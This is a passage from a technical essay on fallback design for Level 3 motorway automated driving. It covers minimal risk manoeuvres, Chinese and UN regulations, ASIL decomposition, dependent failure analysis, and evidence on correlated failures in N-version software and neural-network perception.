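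There is more room for dispute about a narrower hazard, in which the fallback holds the lane for 10 seconds as intended but then cannot stop the car. Here the user has had a warning and time to act. On the invented figures above, roughly 94 to 99 per cent of awake users would have responded, which suggests C2. But a user who responds may still fail to cope, and the figures exclude everyone who is asleep or ill. Proof would also take more participants than most studies have. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of drivers cope, a carmaker needs 29 participants, all of whom cope. To show the same for at least 99 per cent of drivers, it needs 299.

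C3 therefore looks like the better choice for the stopping software as well, although it raises the ASIL by one level. Even Cao and colleagues recommend defining what the car does if the driver fails to take over, though their reason is product liability. The drafters of the new UN rules have not settled a related question. In April 2026, a working paper recorded by GlobalAutoRegs proposed deleting an explanation that implied different fallbacks for two classes of automated driving feature, one of which can hand control to a fallback user. The group had not fully explored the differences and preferred not to speculate.

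## Bringing the car to a stop with what still works

If the user of the motorway car never responds, the fallback has to choose a place to stop and get there with whatever sensors, steering and brakes still work. ISO 23793 is the standard for this minimal risk manoeuvre, and its first part, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5.

ISO's stated aim is to stop the car in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest. The car may break traffic rules to reduce the risk, for example by stopping in its lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself, even if its planner restarts successfully halfway through the stop.

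The standard leaves out how the software detects a failure and decides to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible causes. It also leaves safety requirements for the system's design to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. An engineer can therefore use the standard to specify the stop, but not to work out how much of the software must keep running to carry it out.

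### Five places to stop

ISO divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. The first part of its standard sets detailed requirements for the two simplest, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). The shoulder stop (type 3) belongs to a second part, which ISO registered as a new project in August 2024. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies the new UN rules, adds leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible endings.

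In practice a motorway car has about five options, and each needs more working equipment than the one before:

| Manoeuvre | Sensing | Planning | Steering | Braking and drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the current path | The car's own speed and rotation | None, or a stored path | Holds its angle or follows the stored path | Stable braking |
| Stop in the lane | Lane markings and traffic ahead | A path within the lane, updated constantly | Full control | Braking adjusted to traffic |
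| Move to the slow lane, then stop | Also the side and rear | Choosing a gap and changing lanes | Full control | Also drive, to match the speed of the gap |
| Stop on the shoulder | Also the shoulder's edge and anything standing on it | Also where the shoulder begins and ends | Full control | As above |
| Drive on to an exit | All of this, plus an accurate position | A route and a slip road | Full control | Drive for several minutes |

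Stopping on the current path is the only option for a car that has lost its view of the road, but it works poorly on a bend. If the wheels straighten on the bend of 1,000-metre radius while the car brakes from 130 km/h at 4 m/s², the car ends up 13 metres to the side. Holding the steering at the angle of the bend works much better, but only while the bend continues. If the road straightens 60 metres before the car comes to rest, the car stops 1.8 metres off centre, across the lane marking.

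Engineers tend to forget drive power when they list what a stop requires. A car that loses drive power at 80 km/h might still coast about 700 metres before slowing to 40 km/h, which is often far enough to reach the shoulder. If the software brakes before searching for the shoulder, the car loses that coasting distance.

The exit is the most comfortable place to stop but the hardest to reach safely. A slip road usually ends at a junction with traffic lights, cyclists and pedestrians, which a motorway system does not have to handle. For a Level 3 car, continuing to an exit therefore makes sense only if there is somewhere to stop before the junction, such as a service area.

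### Matching the manoeuvre to what is left

Cao and colleagues recommend comparing the information the sensors can still supply with the information the manoeuvre needs. They want designers to minimise the situations where the two don't match, with redundant parts if necessary. The car has to make this comparison after every fault, so its software needs a list of what each manoeuvre requires and an up-to-date record of what still works.

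For the motorway car, the list might lead to these choices:

| What still works | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| All-round sensing, position, steering, brakes and drive | Stop on the shoulder |
| The same, but there is no shoulder within reach | Move to the slow lane and stop, or drive on to a service area if one is close |
| All-round sensing, but no map or position | Move to the slow lane; use the shoulder only if the sensors can confirm that it is there and empty |
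| Forward sensing, steering and brakes | Stop in the lane |
| All-round sensing, steering and brakes, but no drive | Roll to the shoulder while the speed lasts |
| Steering and brakes, but no view of the road | Follow the stored stopping path |
| Brakes, but no steering motor | Stop on the current path, braking individual wheels to correct the direction |
| Nothing in the automated driving system | A separate vehicle function stops the car |

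ISO calls the separate function in the last row a failure mitigation strategy. It brings the car to a controlled stop in its path after a failure so catastrophic that the automated driving system can no longer control the car, or after the user has ignored a takeover request for a long time. ISO does not count this as a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the automated driving system does not perform it. The distinction matters because, if the function runs on the brake system's own computer, it can keep working after a fault that disables every planner in the car.

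The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) also ties stopping behaviour to the state of the car and the road. The consortium, an industry group, called the document an interim work product, and it is still largely up to the carmaker to choose the manoeuvre.

The record of what works must include more than the driving software's own error messages. In another proposal for the UN guidance, UNECE lists three kinds of relevant fault: warnings from other vehicle systems, faults that trigger no warning but that a driver would notice, and faults in the automated driving system itself. A brake that pulls to one side might be an example of the second kind. A driver would feel it in the steering wheel, but the software has to infer it from the car repeatedly drifting off its path.

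### When the main planner fails

Suppose the motorway car is in the middle lane of three when its main planner crashes. The fallback has its own forward, side and rear sensing, and the map shows a continuous shoulder. The first row of the table applies, so the fallback aims for the shoulder, which takes the 44 seconds calculated earlier. At every stage it also keeps a simpler stop ready:

| Time after the crash | What the fallback does | The stop it keeps ready |
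|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | Holds the lane and asks the user to take over | In the middle lane |
| 10–17 s | Slows to 80 km/h | In the middle lane |
| 17–25 s | Changes to the slow lane | In the middle lane until it starts to cross the marking, then in the slow lane |
| 25–33 s | Moves on to the shoulder | In the slow lane until it starts to cross, then on the shoulder |
| 33–44 s | Brakes to a standstill | The same stop, with harder braking |

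In each cycle, the fallback plans the next short piece of driving and a complete stop that starts where that piece ends. It sends the new piece to the steering only if the whole stop is free of collisions. If it cannot find a suitable pair, it carries out the stop from the previous cycle, which starts at the point the car has now reached. As long as the first stop was safe and other vehicles behave as assumed, the car always has a safe stop available.

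Those assumptions have to be more cautious for a fallback with fewer sensors. It should treat any area it cannot observe as if a vehicle might come out of it, and assume that the car ahead could brake fully at any moment. The gap it needs is then

v·τ + v² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the car's speed, τ its reaction time, b its own braking, u the speed of the vehicle ahead and B that vehicle's hardest braking. Take a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, 8 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, and 4 m/s² for the fallback. Both vehicles are travelling at the same speed:

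| Speed | Gap needed if the fallback brakes at 4 m/s² | At 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 92 m | 11 m |
| 80 km/h | 38 m | 7 m |

A main planner that can brake at 8 m/s² might reasonably follow at 65 metres. If the planner software crashes, the fallback starts with that gap and cannot stop safely by braking gently, even if it begins in its first cycle. It would need to brake at about 4.8 m/s². So either the fallback must be able to brake harder than it normally would, or the main planner must leave a gap that suits the fallback on every journey, even though the failure may never happen. The first option is better for traffic and for the customer, but it requires the car to still be able to brake hard after the fault.

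Too much caution can also prevent the lane changes. In dense traffic, a fallback that assumes the worst about every other driver may never find a gap that meets its safety criteria. It needs a time limit, after which it no longer tries to reach the shoulder and stops the car in the best lane it has reached.

### When rear sensing fails just before a lane change

In the second case, the main planner is working, but the user has not responded and the car has slowed to 80 km/h to move from the middle lane to the slow lane. The rear sensors fail while the indicator is on. Their last usable measurement showed 100 metres of clear road behind the car in the slow lane.

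The software can work out how long that measurement remains useful. Suppose a vehicle was just beyond the 100 metres, travelling at 130 km/h and closing at 13.9 metres per second. If its driver takes a second to react to the car moving across and then brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by 46 metres before the vehicle slows to 80 km/h. The vehicle would take 3.9 seconds to close the other 54 metres, so the measurement remains useful for that long.

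A lane change takes about 4 seconds. If the car has not started one when the failure comes, it should stay in its lane, because the old measurement would expire before the car reached the new lane. If the failure comes one second into the lane change, only 3 seconds remain, and it is better to finish. Turning back would also take time, and the driver behind in the middle lane may already be closing up, expecting the car to leave. The calculation is rough because it ignores a motorcycle or a vehicle that joins the slow lane from a slip road.

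The car has stayed in the middle lane and can no longer change lanes. A 2025 supplement to Regulation 157, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, allows even a healthy system to make regular lane changes only on roads where it can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. According to the table, the car should now stop in its lane, but it need not stop immediately if the minimal risk manoeuvre has not yet begun. A car moving at 80 km/h in the middle lane is much less dangerous than a stationary one, since traffic at 130 km/h approaches it at only 50 km/h. Collision energy rises with the square of the closing speed, so a collision at 50 km/h would have about a seventh of the energy of hitting the stationary car. Regulation 157 sets no maximum wait for the user, so the carmaker could keep the car moving with its hazard lights on, make the warnings more insistent, and stop it only after another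 minute or so.

### A second fault during the manoeuvre

ISO allows a car to switch from one type of manoeuvre to another partway through. The safest approach is for each manoeuvre to leave a simpler one available in case something else fails. For example, if a car heading for the shoulder loses its rear sensors, it can still stop in its lane. If it then loses its forward sensors, it can still follow a stored path.

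If the fallback software crashes when the car is halfway across a lane marking and the stored path runs straight ahead, the car stops across two lanes and blocks both. The stored path therefore has to change during the lane change. The path should end in the old lane until the car crosses the marking, and in the new lane after that.

Slowing down before changing lanes also helps if a second fault occurs, because a stored stop is more reliable at lower speeds. Braking at 4 m/s² from 80 km/h, the car needs only 62 metres to stop.

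An independent second fault within these 44 seconds is very unlikely, but the two faults may share a cause.

### Is a stopped car safe?

Definitions of the minimal risk condition now describe the risk as reduced rather than minimised. In January 2020, the likelihood of a collision was "minimised" in this condition, according to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020). By June, BSI's version described a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Similarly, in one table of the new UN regulation, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre", according to GlobalAutoRegs. "Mitigated" is more accurate, since stopping reduces the risk but, as Stolte and colleagues point out, may still leave it too high.

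The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes between attainable and expected minimal risk conditions. The attainable condition is the best the car can reach given all its faults, including those in its automated driving system. The expected condition is what the car should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any limits of the automated driving system. SAE J3016 defines "minimal risk condition" in the first sense, but people often use it in the second.

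For the motorway car with a fallback that has no rear sensing, the attainable condition is a stop in the middle lane. The expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the steering and brakes work and the shoulder is empty. Under J3016, the carmaker can truthfully say that the car reached a minimal risk condition, but it could say the same of a car with an even worse fallback. The difference between the attainable and expected conditions shows how much the missing redundancy worsens the outcome.

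The danger of stopping in the lane depends mostly on whether the drivers behind notice the car in time. At 130 km/h, a driver who reacts in 2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 181 metres to stop. On a straight road by day, the driver can easily see that far. But if the driver is following a van at a 2-second gap, and the van swerves around the stopped car 1.5 seconds before reaching it, the driver first sees the car from 126 metres away and hits it at about 92 km/h.

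Britain has turned hard shoulders into traffic lanes on some roads, which leaves more broken-down vehicles standing in live lanes. In its 2020 review of these roads, the UK Department for Transport found a higher risk of collisions between moving and stopped vehicles, but a lower risk of collisions between moving ones. The higher risk supports stopping on the shoulder, but it is weaker evidence about automated cars, which can slow down in a controlled way with their hazard lights on, whereas a driver with a dead engine may have little choice in how to stop.

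Most documented cases of automated vehicles causing trouble by stopping involve robotaxis, which are Level 4 and drive mostly in cities. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly that stationary robotaxis had obstructed its crews. In December 2025 a power cut in the city switched off traffic lights, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars had asked remote staff to confirm what to do, and too many requests arrived at once. A carmaker with thousands of Level 3 cars should expect something similar if one fault makes many of them stop on the same motorway.

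The most serious case shows that pulling over can be more dangerous than staying stopped. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi (Level 4), which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over would have been the right response. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars.

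Regulators may not learn about many of the cars that stop in unsafe places. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to report cars that fail to reach the stopped condition. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that the rules do not require manufacturers to report a car that reaches that condition in an unsafe place, and do not define an unsafe place. Cao and colleagues want carmakers to check during development that the state at the end of the manoeuvre is safe.

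The stopped car also remains a danger until somebody moves it. Shanghai now requires operators of driverless test vehicles to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide developed with the help of language models. A private Level 3 car has no operator to send anyone, and its only occupant may be unconscious.

### China's standard and the UN regulation

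China published GB 44721-2026, its mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems, on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems but not automated parking, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads during development, and Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

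According to the United Nations notice, the general UN regulation, No. 185, will enter into force around 30 January 2027, when the six-month objection period ends, unless too many countries object.

A parallel global technical regulation becomes law in a different way. Countries that sign up to it are expected to start incorporating all or part of it into their national rules, and must notify the forum if they can't, according to the US road safety agency NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

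The two sets of rules differ most on where the car should stop:

| | China, GB 44721-2026 | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 | Approved by the forum; objection period still running |
| When a Level 3 user does not respond | Minimal risk manoeuvre | Fallback to a mitigated risk condition |
| Where a Level 3 car should stop | At the roadside without obstructing traffic; in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe | Depends on the situation and the system's abilities |
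| Changing lanes | The system must be able to | No fixed manoeuvre |
| After the stop | Hazard lights; automated driving available again only after the driver restarts the car | Full stop with the parking brake on; hazard lights possible |

The Chinese column follows GlobalAutoRegs' summary. For Level 4, it lists a safe area, the roadside or the current lane as stopping places, depending on how severe the failure is. The UN column draws partly on UNECE's proposed guidance, which would not be binding. According to that guidance, the regulation sets out when the car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or how it ends up. The requirement for when the user doesn't respond comes from *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, a supplier.

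In Stanford's terms, the UN rules are closer to the attainable condition and the Chinese standard is closer to the expected one. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The difference could determine the motorway car's architecture. If a planner crash is not a severe failure, a Chinese assessor could expect the fallback to reach the roadside, which requires side and rear sensing on separate hardware. Under the UN rules, a carmaker could argue in its safety case that a fallback with only forward sensors is enough. A company selling in both markets will probably build the more capable fallback and use it everywhere.

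The UN rules may become more specific. In November 2026, China, the United States, the European Union and four other parties proposed a second phase of work, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

### Stopping quickly or driving on

Neither regulation settles how long a damaged system should keep driving to reach a better place. The choice can be written as a comparison. Driving on is safer if

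h·T + q < p₁ − p₂

where h is the risk of an accident per second of degraded driving, T the extra time, q the chance that the fallback gets the lane changes wrong, p₁ the chance of a serious collision after stopping in the lane, and p₂ the same on the shoulder.

Some invented numbers show which terms matter. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the middle lane, help takes 20 minutes to arrive, and 1 driver in 10,000 fails to avoid the stopped car. About 333 vehicles approach the car in that time, so p₁ is roughly 3.3 per cent. If the shoulder is ten times safer, p₂ is 0.3 per cent, and reaching it lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. The extra driving takes 16 seconds. If the fallback meets a situation it cannot handle once in 100 hours, h·T is about 0.004 per cent, so that term hardly matters.

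So for a drive no farther than the shoulder, distance matters much less than q, the chance that the fallback is damaged or wrong about what is beside the car. With these numbers, driving on is the better choice if fewer than about 1 in 33 attempts go wrong. On a quiet road at night with 60 vehicles an hour, the limit falls to about 1 in 550, although tired drivers in the dark may be worse at avoiding a stopped car, which would raise the limit.

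The argument for stopping quickly is that nobody knows q. The software has just failed in a way its developers did not foresee, the cause may still be present, and the Cruise robotaxi shows the danger of moving a car based on a wrong picture of the situation. Stopping in the lane also requires fewer functions, so fewer can go wrong. On the other hand, a carmaker can test the fallback's lane changes extensively before the car goes on sale, but it cannot control the drivers who come up behind a stopped car.

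At 130 km/h, the case for stopping on the shoulder looks stronger, provided that the fallback has its own rear sensing and has checked it since the fault. Otherwise, the car should stay in its lane. In a traffic jam, a lane stop is usually good enough because the vehicles behind are slow and close enough to notice the car stopping. Driving past a usable shoulder to reach an exit is hard to justify at any speed, since the car gains little and has to rely on the damaged system for minutes.

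## Showing that one software fault cannot disable every channel

The motorway car can reach the shoulder after a planner crash only if whatever crashed the planner does not also disable the fallback. A second copy of the planner would usually crash at the same junction, though it might keep running by chance if the fault depends on exact timing.

Running copies of the same software on separate chips helps when a chip breaks, but not when the software itself is faulty, because every copy has the same fault. *SafeDSE* (2026), a method for choosing safety architectures, separates the argument about hardware faults from the argument about software faults. Putting a checker on its own processor supports the hardware argument. The checker supports the software argument only if its developers also built it differently from the planner, so that it does not repeat the planner's fault.

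### Sharing an ASIL D requirement

The motorway car's goal of keeping a valid path has ASIL D, and ASIL decomposition, which Part 9 of ISO 26262 covers, can split it between two redundant elements. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits. QM stands for ordinary quality management, and the letter in brackets records the original level:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
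|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D + QM |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C + QM |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

The carmaker could develop both the main planner and the fallback to ASIL B. It could instead develop a small fallback to ASIL D and leave the very large main planner at QM, which appears to take less work.

Each element must satisfy the requirement by itself, which the BMW sensor channels that Werling and colleagues describe could not do. The two elements must also be sufficiently independent. If they are not, both inherit the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019). By the same logic, anything both channels depend on, such as the selector, stays at ASIL D.

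*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), which draws on experience of developing the standard, adds that decomposition applies to systematic failures and does not relax the hardware requirements for random failures. The paper also reports that companies have applied decomposition in ways that do not fully match its intent.

### When switching off is not an answer

A requirement is much easier to split between two components if the system may shut down. For example, a planner that never errs satisfies the requirement "the system must never send a wrong path", and so does a checker that blocks every wrong path, so the requirement splits naturally between them.

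*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two older systems of this kind. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Backup procedures then let the aircraft fly on and land. Swedish State Railways set the signals around Gothenburg to red when two programs disagreed, so its system, like the A310's, did not need to determine which program was right.

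When the two planners in a motorway car disagree, the car must identify which one is wrong, because disconnecting both would break the requirement to keep the software running until the car is safe. If each planner fails once in 1,000 hours, at different times, a car that can only compare them would disconnect both about once in 500 hours, twice as often as a single planner would fail.

The requirement for a valid path therefore breaks into three parts, and only two of them can be split:

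- The main planner or the fallback must be able to supply a valid path. A checker cannot count as one of these two, because it produces no path.
- The main planner must not send a wrong path, or its checker must catch it. This is the older kind of split.
- The selector must switch to the right channel in time. Nothing else can do this job, so it stays at ASIL D.

### Looking for what the channels share

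To claim that two channels are independent, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis, a search for single events that could disable both. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, a certification company's guide to the 2011 edition, distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading failures. In a common-cause failure, one event makes both elements fail, as when the odd lane layout reaches both planners. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail. A crashing main planner might flood the network with error messages, so that the fallback's sensor data arrives too late. Two elements are independent if neither kind of failure leads to the violation of a safety goal.

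For the motorway car, the engineers could trace each channel from the sensors to the steering and list everything that both use. For each shared item, they would ask what happens if it stops, runs late or supplies wrong data, and whether any valid path remains. If none does, they could give the fallback its own version of the item, make the fallback work without it, or develop the shared item to ASIL D and defend that decision. They would then repeat the search, because the channels may also share the countermeasures.

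| Shared item | How it could disable both channels | Countermeasure | Evidence for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A fault in its core halts every program | A different operating system for the fallback | Build records; a test that crashes one system while the car drives |
| Hypervisor, which divides one computer among several operating systems | It stops giving either channel computing time | A separate computer for the fallback | A record of which program runs where; a test that halts the hypervisor |
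| Middleware | One malformed message crashes the same library in both | A simpler link for the fallback | A full list of libraries; tests with corrupt messages |
| Compiler | It turns correct code into the same wrong instructions twice | A second compiler, or one qualified for the ASIL | The qualification report; tests of the compiled program |
| Clock | The time jumps, and both reject their sensor data as old | A local clock in each computer that checks the shared one | Tests with time jumps and counter overflows |
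| Map | A wrong lane leads both the same way | A fallback that holds the lane from its sensors alone | Simulated drives with deliberately wrong maps |
| Configuration | One file gives both the wrong sensor position | Separate files and plausibility checks | Tests with wrong values |
| Software update | One bad release reaches both | Updates at different times | Tests of every permitted mix of old and new versions |
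| Requirements | Both teams receive the same wrong assumption | A separate hazard analysis and specification for the fallback | Reviews by people who wrote neither; recordings from unusual roads |
| Training data | Neither network has seen the odd layout | Different data and sensors, or a fallback that does not rely on learning | Shared errors counted on the same test set |

The clock is an easily overlooked source of shared failure. A counter that stores microseconds in 32 bits returns to zero after 71.6 minutes, well within a long motorway journey. If both channels use such a counter and start when the car does, their counters overflow at the same time, and a shared fault in handling the overflow disables both channels.

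Some countermeasures have drawbacks. If the carmaker updates the main planner in March and the fallback in April, it has a month to discover a bad release while the fallback is unaffected. But any security hole in the fallback stays open for that month, and the engineers have to test one more combination of versions. A fallback that doesn't use the map is safe from map errors, but it has to confirm with its own sensors that there is a shoulder to stop on.

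Using several sensors does not remove the problem either. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that redundancy can break down when software freezes or delays sensor data before the car combines it. Calibration errors can also undermine it, because the measurements no longer line up even though each sensor appears healthy. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that camera, radar and lidar are not independent once they feed a single model of the surroundings, even if they view the same stretch of road.

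A table like this grows quickly for a real car. *Fail-operational Safety Architecture for ADAS/AD Systems* (Sari, 2020) describes a way to automate the dependent failure analysis, using a formal model of the architecture that includes controllers with multicore processors. If the model records which core, memory and power supply each program uses, a script can list what two channels have in common and repeat the search after every design change. This improves on a spreadsheet, but the script can find only what somebody has put in the model. It is far more likely to find a shared clock than an assumption that two teams share without knowing it. Sari and Reuss's extension of the analysis to shortcomings in sensing and perception is therefore a useful complement.

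In a Stuttgart thesis on fail-operational vehicle control, Schmid (2021) noted that earlier work had covered individual aspects of such systems but had not sufficiently proved their functional safety.

### Programs on one chip

If the fallback runs on the same chip as other software, the carmaker also needs freedom from interference, meaning that no cascading failure between the programs violates a safety goal. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, lists three ways one program can interfere with another: overwriting its memory, taking its computing time, or disturbing its communication.

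If the main planner and the fallback share a chip, the planner could write past the end of its list and overwrite the fallback's data. ZVEI describes several defences. The software can detect the damage by placing a known pattern between the two memory areas and checking regularly that it is intact, or by storing each important value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and comparing the two. A memory protection unit, a part of the processor that blocks writes outside a program's own area, prevents the damage.

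ZVEI accepts detecting interference instead of preventing it if the car stays safe with the resulting degraded function. Detection is usually enough for a system that may switch off, but not for the fallback, because detecting that something has overwritten the fallback's memory still leaves the car without a fallback. Memory protection is therefore the sensible choice for the fallback, and ZVEI calls it typical for ASIL C and D. The equivalent for computing time is a reserved share that no other program can use.

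ISO 26262's criteria for programs sharing a computer address interference by a lower-ASIL program with a higher-ASIL one. If the main planner and the fallback are both ASIL B(D), exida interprets this to mean that neither can "interfere" with the other in this sense, although one may still cause the other to fail. An engineer who checked only those criteria could wrongly conclude that the two planners need no separation.

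ZVEI describes an alternative in which all software on the chip is developed to the highest ASIL, which avoids partitions and the slowdown they cause. But ZVEI notes that such software can still contain errors, and the design does not stop them from spreading. Partitions, in turn, do not help when the chip loses power. The fallback therefore needs its own chip, where partitions protect it from less critical programs such as data logging.

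### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Even if the carmaker has resolved every item in the table and two separate teams have written the two planners, the planners could still fail together. Knight and Leveson studied this possibility for software in general.

Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the same million inputs, and the researchers compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

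Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its successors. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

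For a car with one main channel and one fallback, how often each pair of versions failed together matters more than the total. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 of those inputs and on 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. A car with version 8 as its main program and version 20 as its fallback would have gained nothing from the fallback. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. There was no obvious way to predict from the programmers' backgrounds which pairs would work well as a main program and fallback.

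The shared mistakes were ordinary. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a weak grasp of geometry, not to the specification.

A model by Eckhardt and Lee from 1985 helps to explain such results. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Then

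P(one program fails) = mean of θ

P(both programs fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 road layout in 1,000 is difficult, and two teams that never communicate each write a planner that fails on a random half of the difficult layouts and on no others. Each planner then fails on 1 layout in 2,000. If their failures were independent across all layouts, both would fail on 1 in 4 million, but they actually fail together on 1 in 4,000. The fallback would therefore fail in half of the cases where the main planner fails.

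### The dispute over the experiment

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, who had promoted the multi-version method, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph objected that the programming in Knight and Leveson's experiment was casual and the testing inadequate. They argued that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults Knight and Leveson found. In their own six-version experiment at UCLA, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

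*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that independence is a property of failures, not faults. Two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. The reply cites a larger NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which also rejected independence. That study used 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, its development method was close to that of the UCLA experiment, and Kelly was on the team.

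That settles the main point fairly well, at least for small programs. It does not show that diversity is useless, and Knight and Leveson never said so. Their reply gives average failure rates for single versions and for groups of three that vote:

| Experiment | One version | Three versions voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 17 times |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |

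If failures had been independent, the first group's failure rate with voting would have been roughly 0.0000015, so the actual benefit of voting was large but far below the theoretical one.

Joseph held that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no output when one is due, since otherwise a program that always aborts would count as perfectly reliable. Their definition of failure is plainly the right one for a Level 3 car travelling at 130 km/h.

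Other objections to the experiment are harder to answer. The longest version had only 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. However, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions.

### The same task for AI coding agents

Independent teams are expensive, but AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models, which wrote programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

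The failures were correlated again, with 429 coincident failures against an expected 115. Pairing programs written in different languages did not remove the correlation, and neither did pairing programs from different agent systems. Among the 146 different-language pairs in which both programs failed, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

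Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of that 387, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting works well against an occasional bad version but cannot remove a mistake that most versions share, and the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs. A carmaker that asked two different agents for a planner and a fallback could easily get the same fault in both programs.

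### Perception that learns

A planner depends on information about the road, most of which comes from neural networks. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used 2,000 images from a driving simulator to test how far different networks cover each other's errors. A single detector was right about 81 per cent of the objects, counting its false detections as errors. At least one of five results was right in 90 per cent of cases when that network was given four more camera views, and in 96 per cent when five different networks used the same view. In the remaining 4 per cent, all five networks were wrong, so no voting method could produce the right answer.

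They also tried every pair from seven networks. Their figures for "both wrong" and "at least one wrong" allow a comparison with the most that independent errors could produce:

| Pair | Both wrong | At most, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 5.2% |

FCOS and SSD were the best pair, but they still shared nearly twice as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. Nagao and Machida conclude that networks of different design complement each other better than close relatives such as the two YOLO versions. Their results mostly support this, but SSD and YOLOv5n come from different families and were the worst of the 21 pairs. A carmaker has to measure the overlap, because the names of the designs don't reliably predict it. The study counted general detection errors in one simulated town,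 and many would not endanger a car.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) also found that networks working on the same sensor data make correlated errors, so redundancy helps far less than it would if their errors were independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found the correlation strongest where models share algorithms, training data or the large pretrained model they build on. Using different kinds of sensor is probably a better remedy. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that radar copes with bad weather but may fail around metal objects, while the reverse is true of cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it, while lidar tends to detect objects that are not there. This argument is sound for the physics of the sensors, but the software that processes their data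 can still reintroduce shared errors.

Guidance now reflects these findings. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends diversity but advises developers not to assume that failures are independent, and to use experimental data on correlation where possible. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) proposes crediting redundancy only where the channels share no failure modes, or where the statistical model accounts for the dependence.

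### How much diversity the car needs

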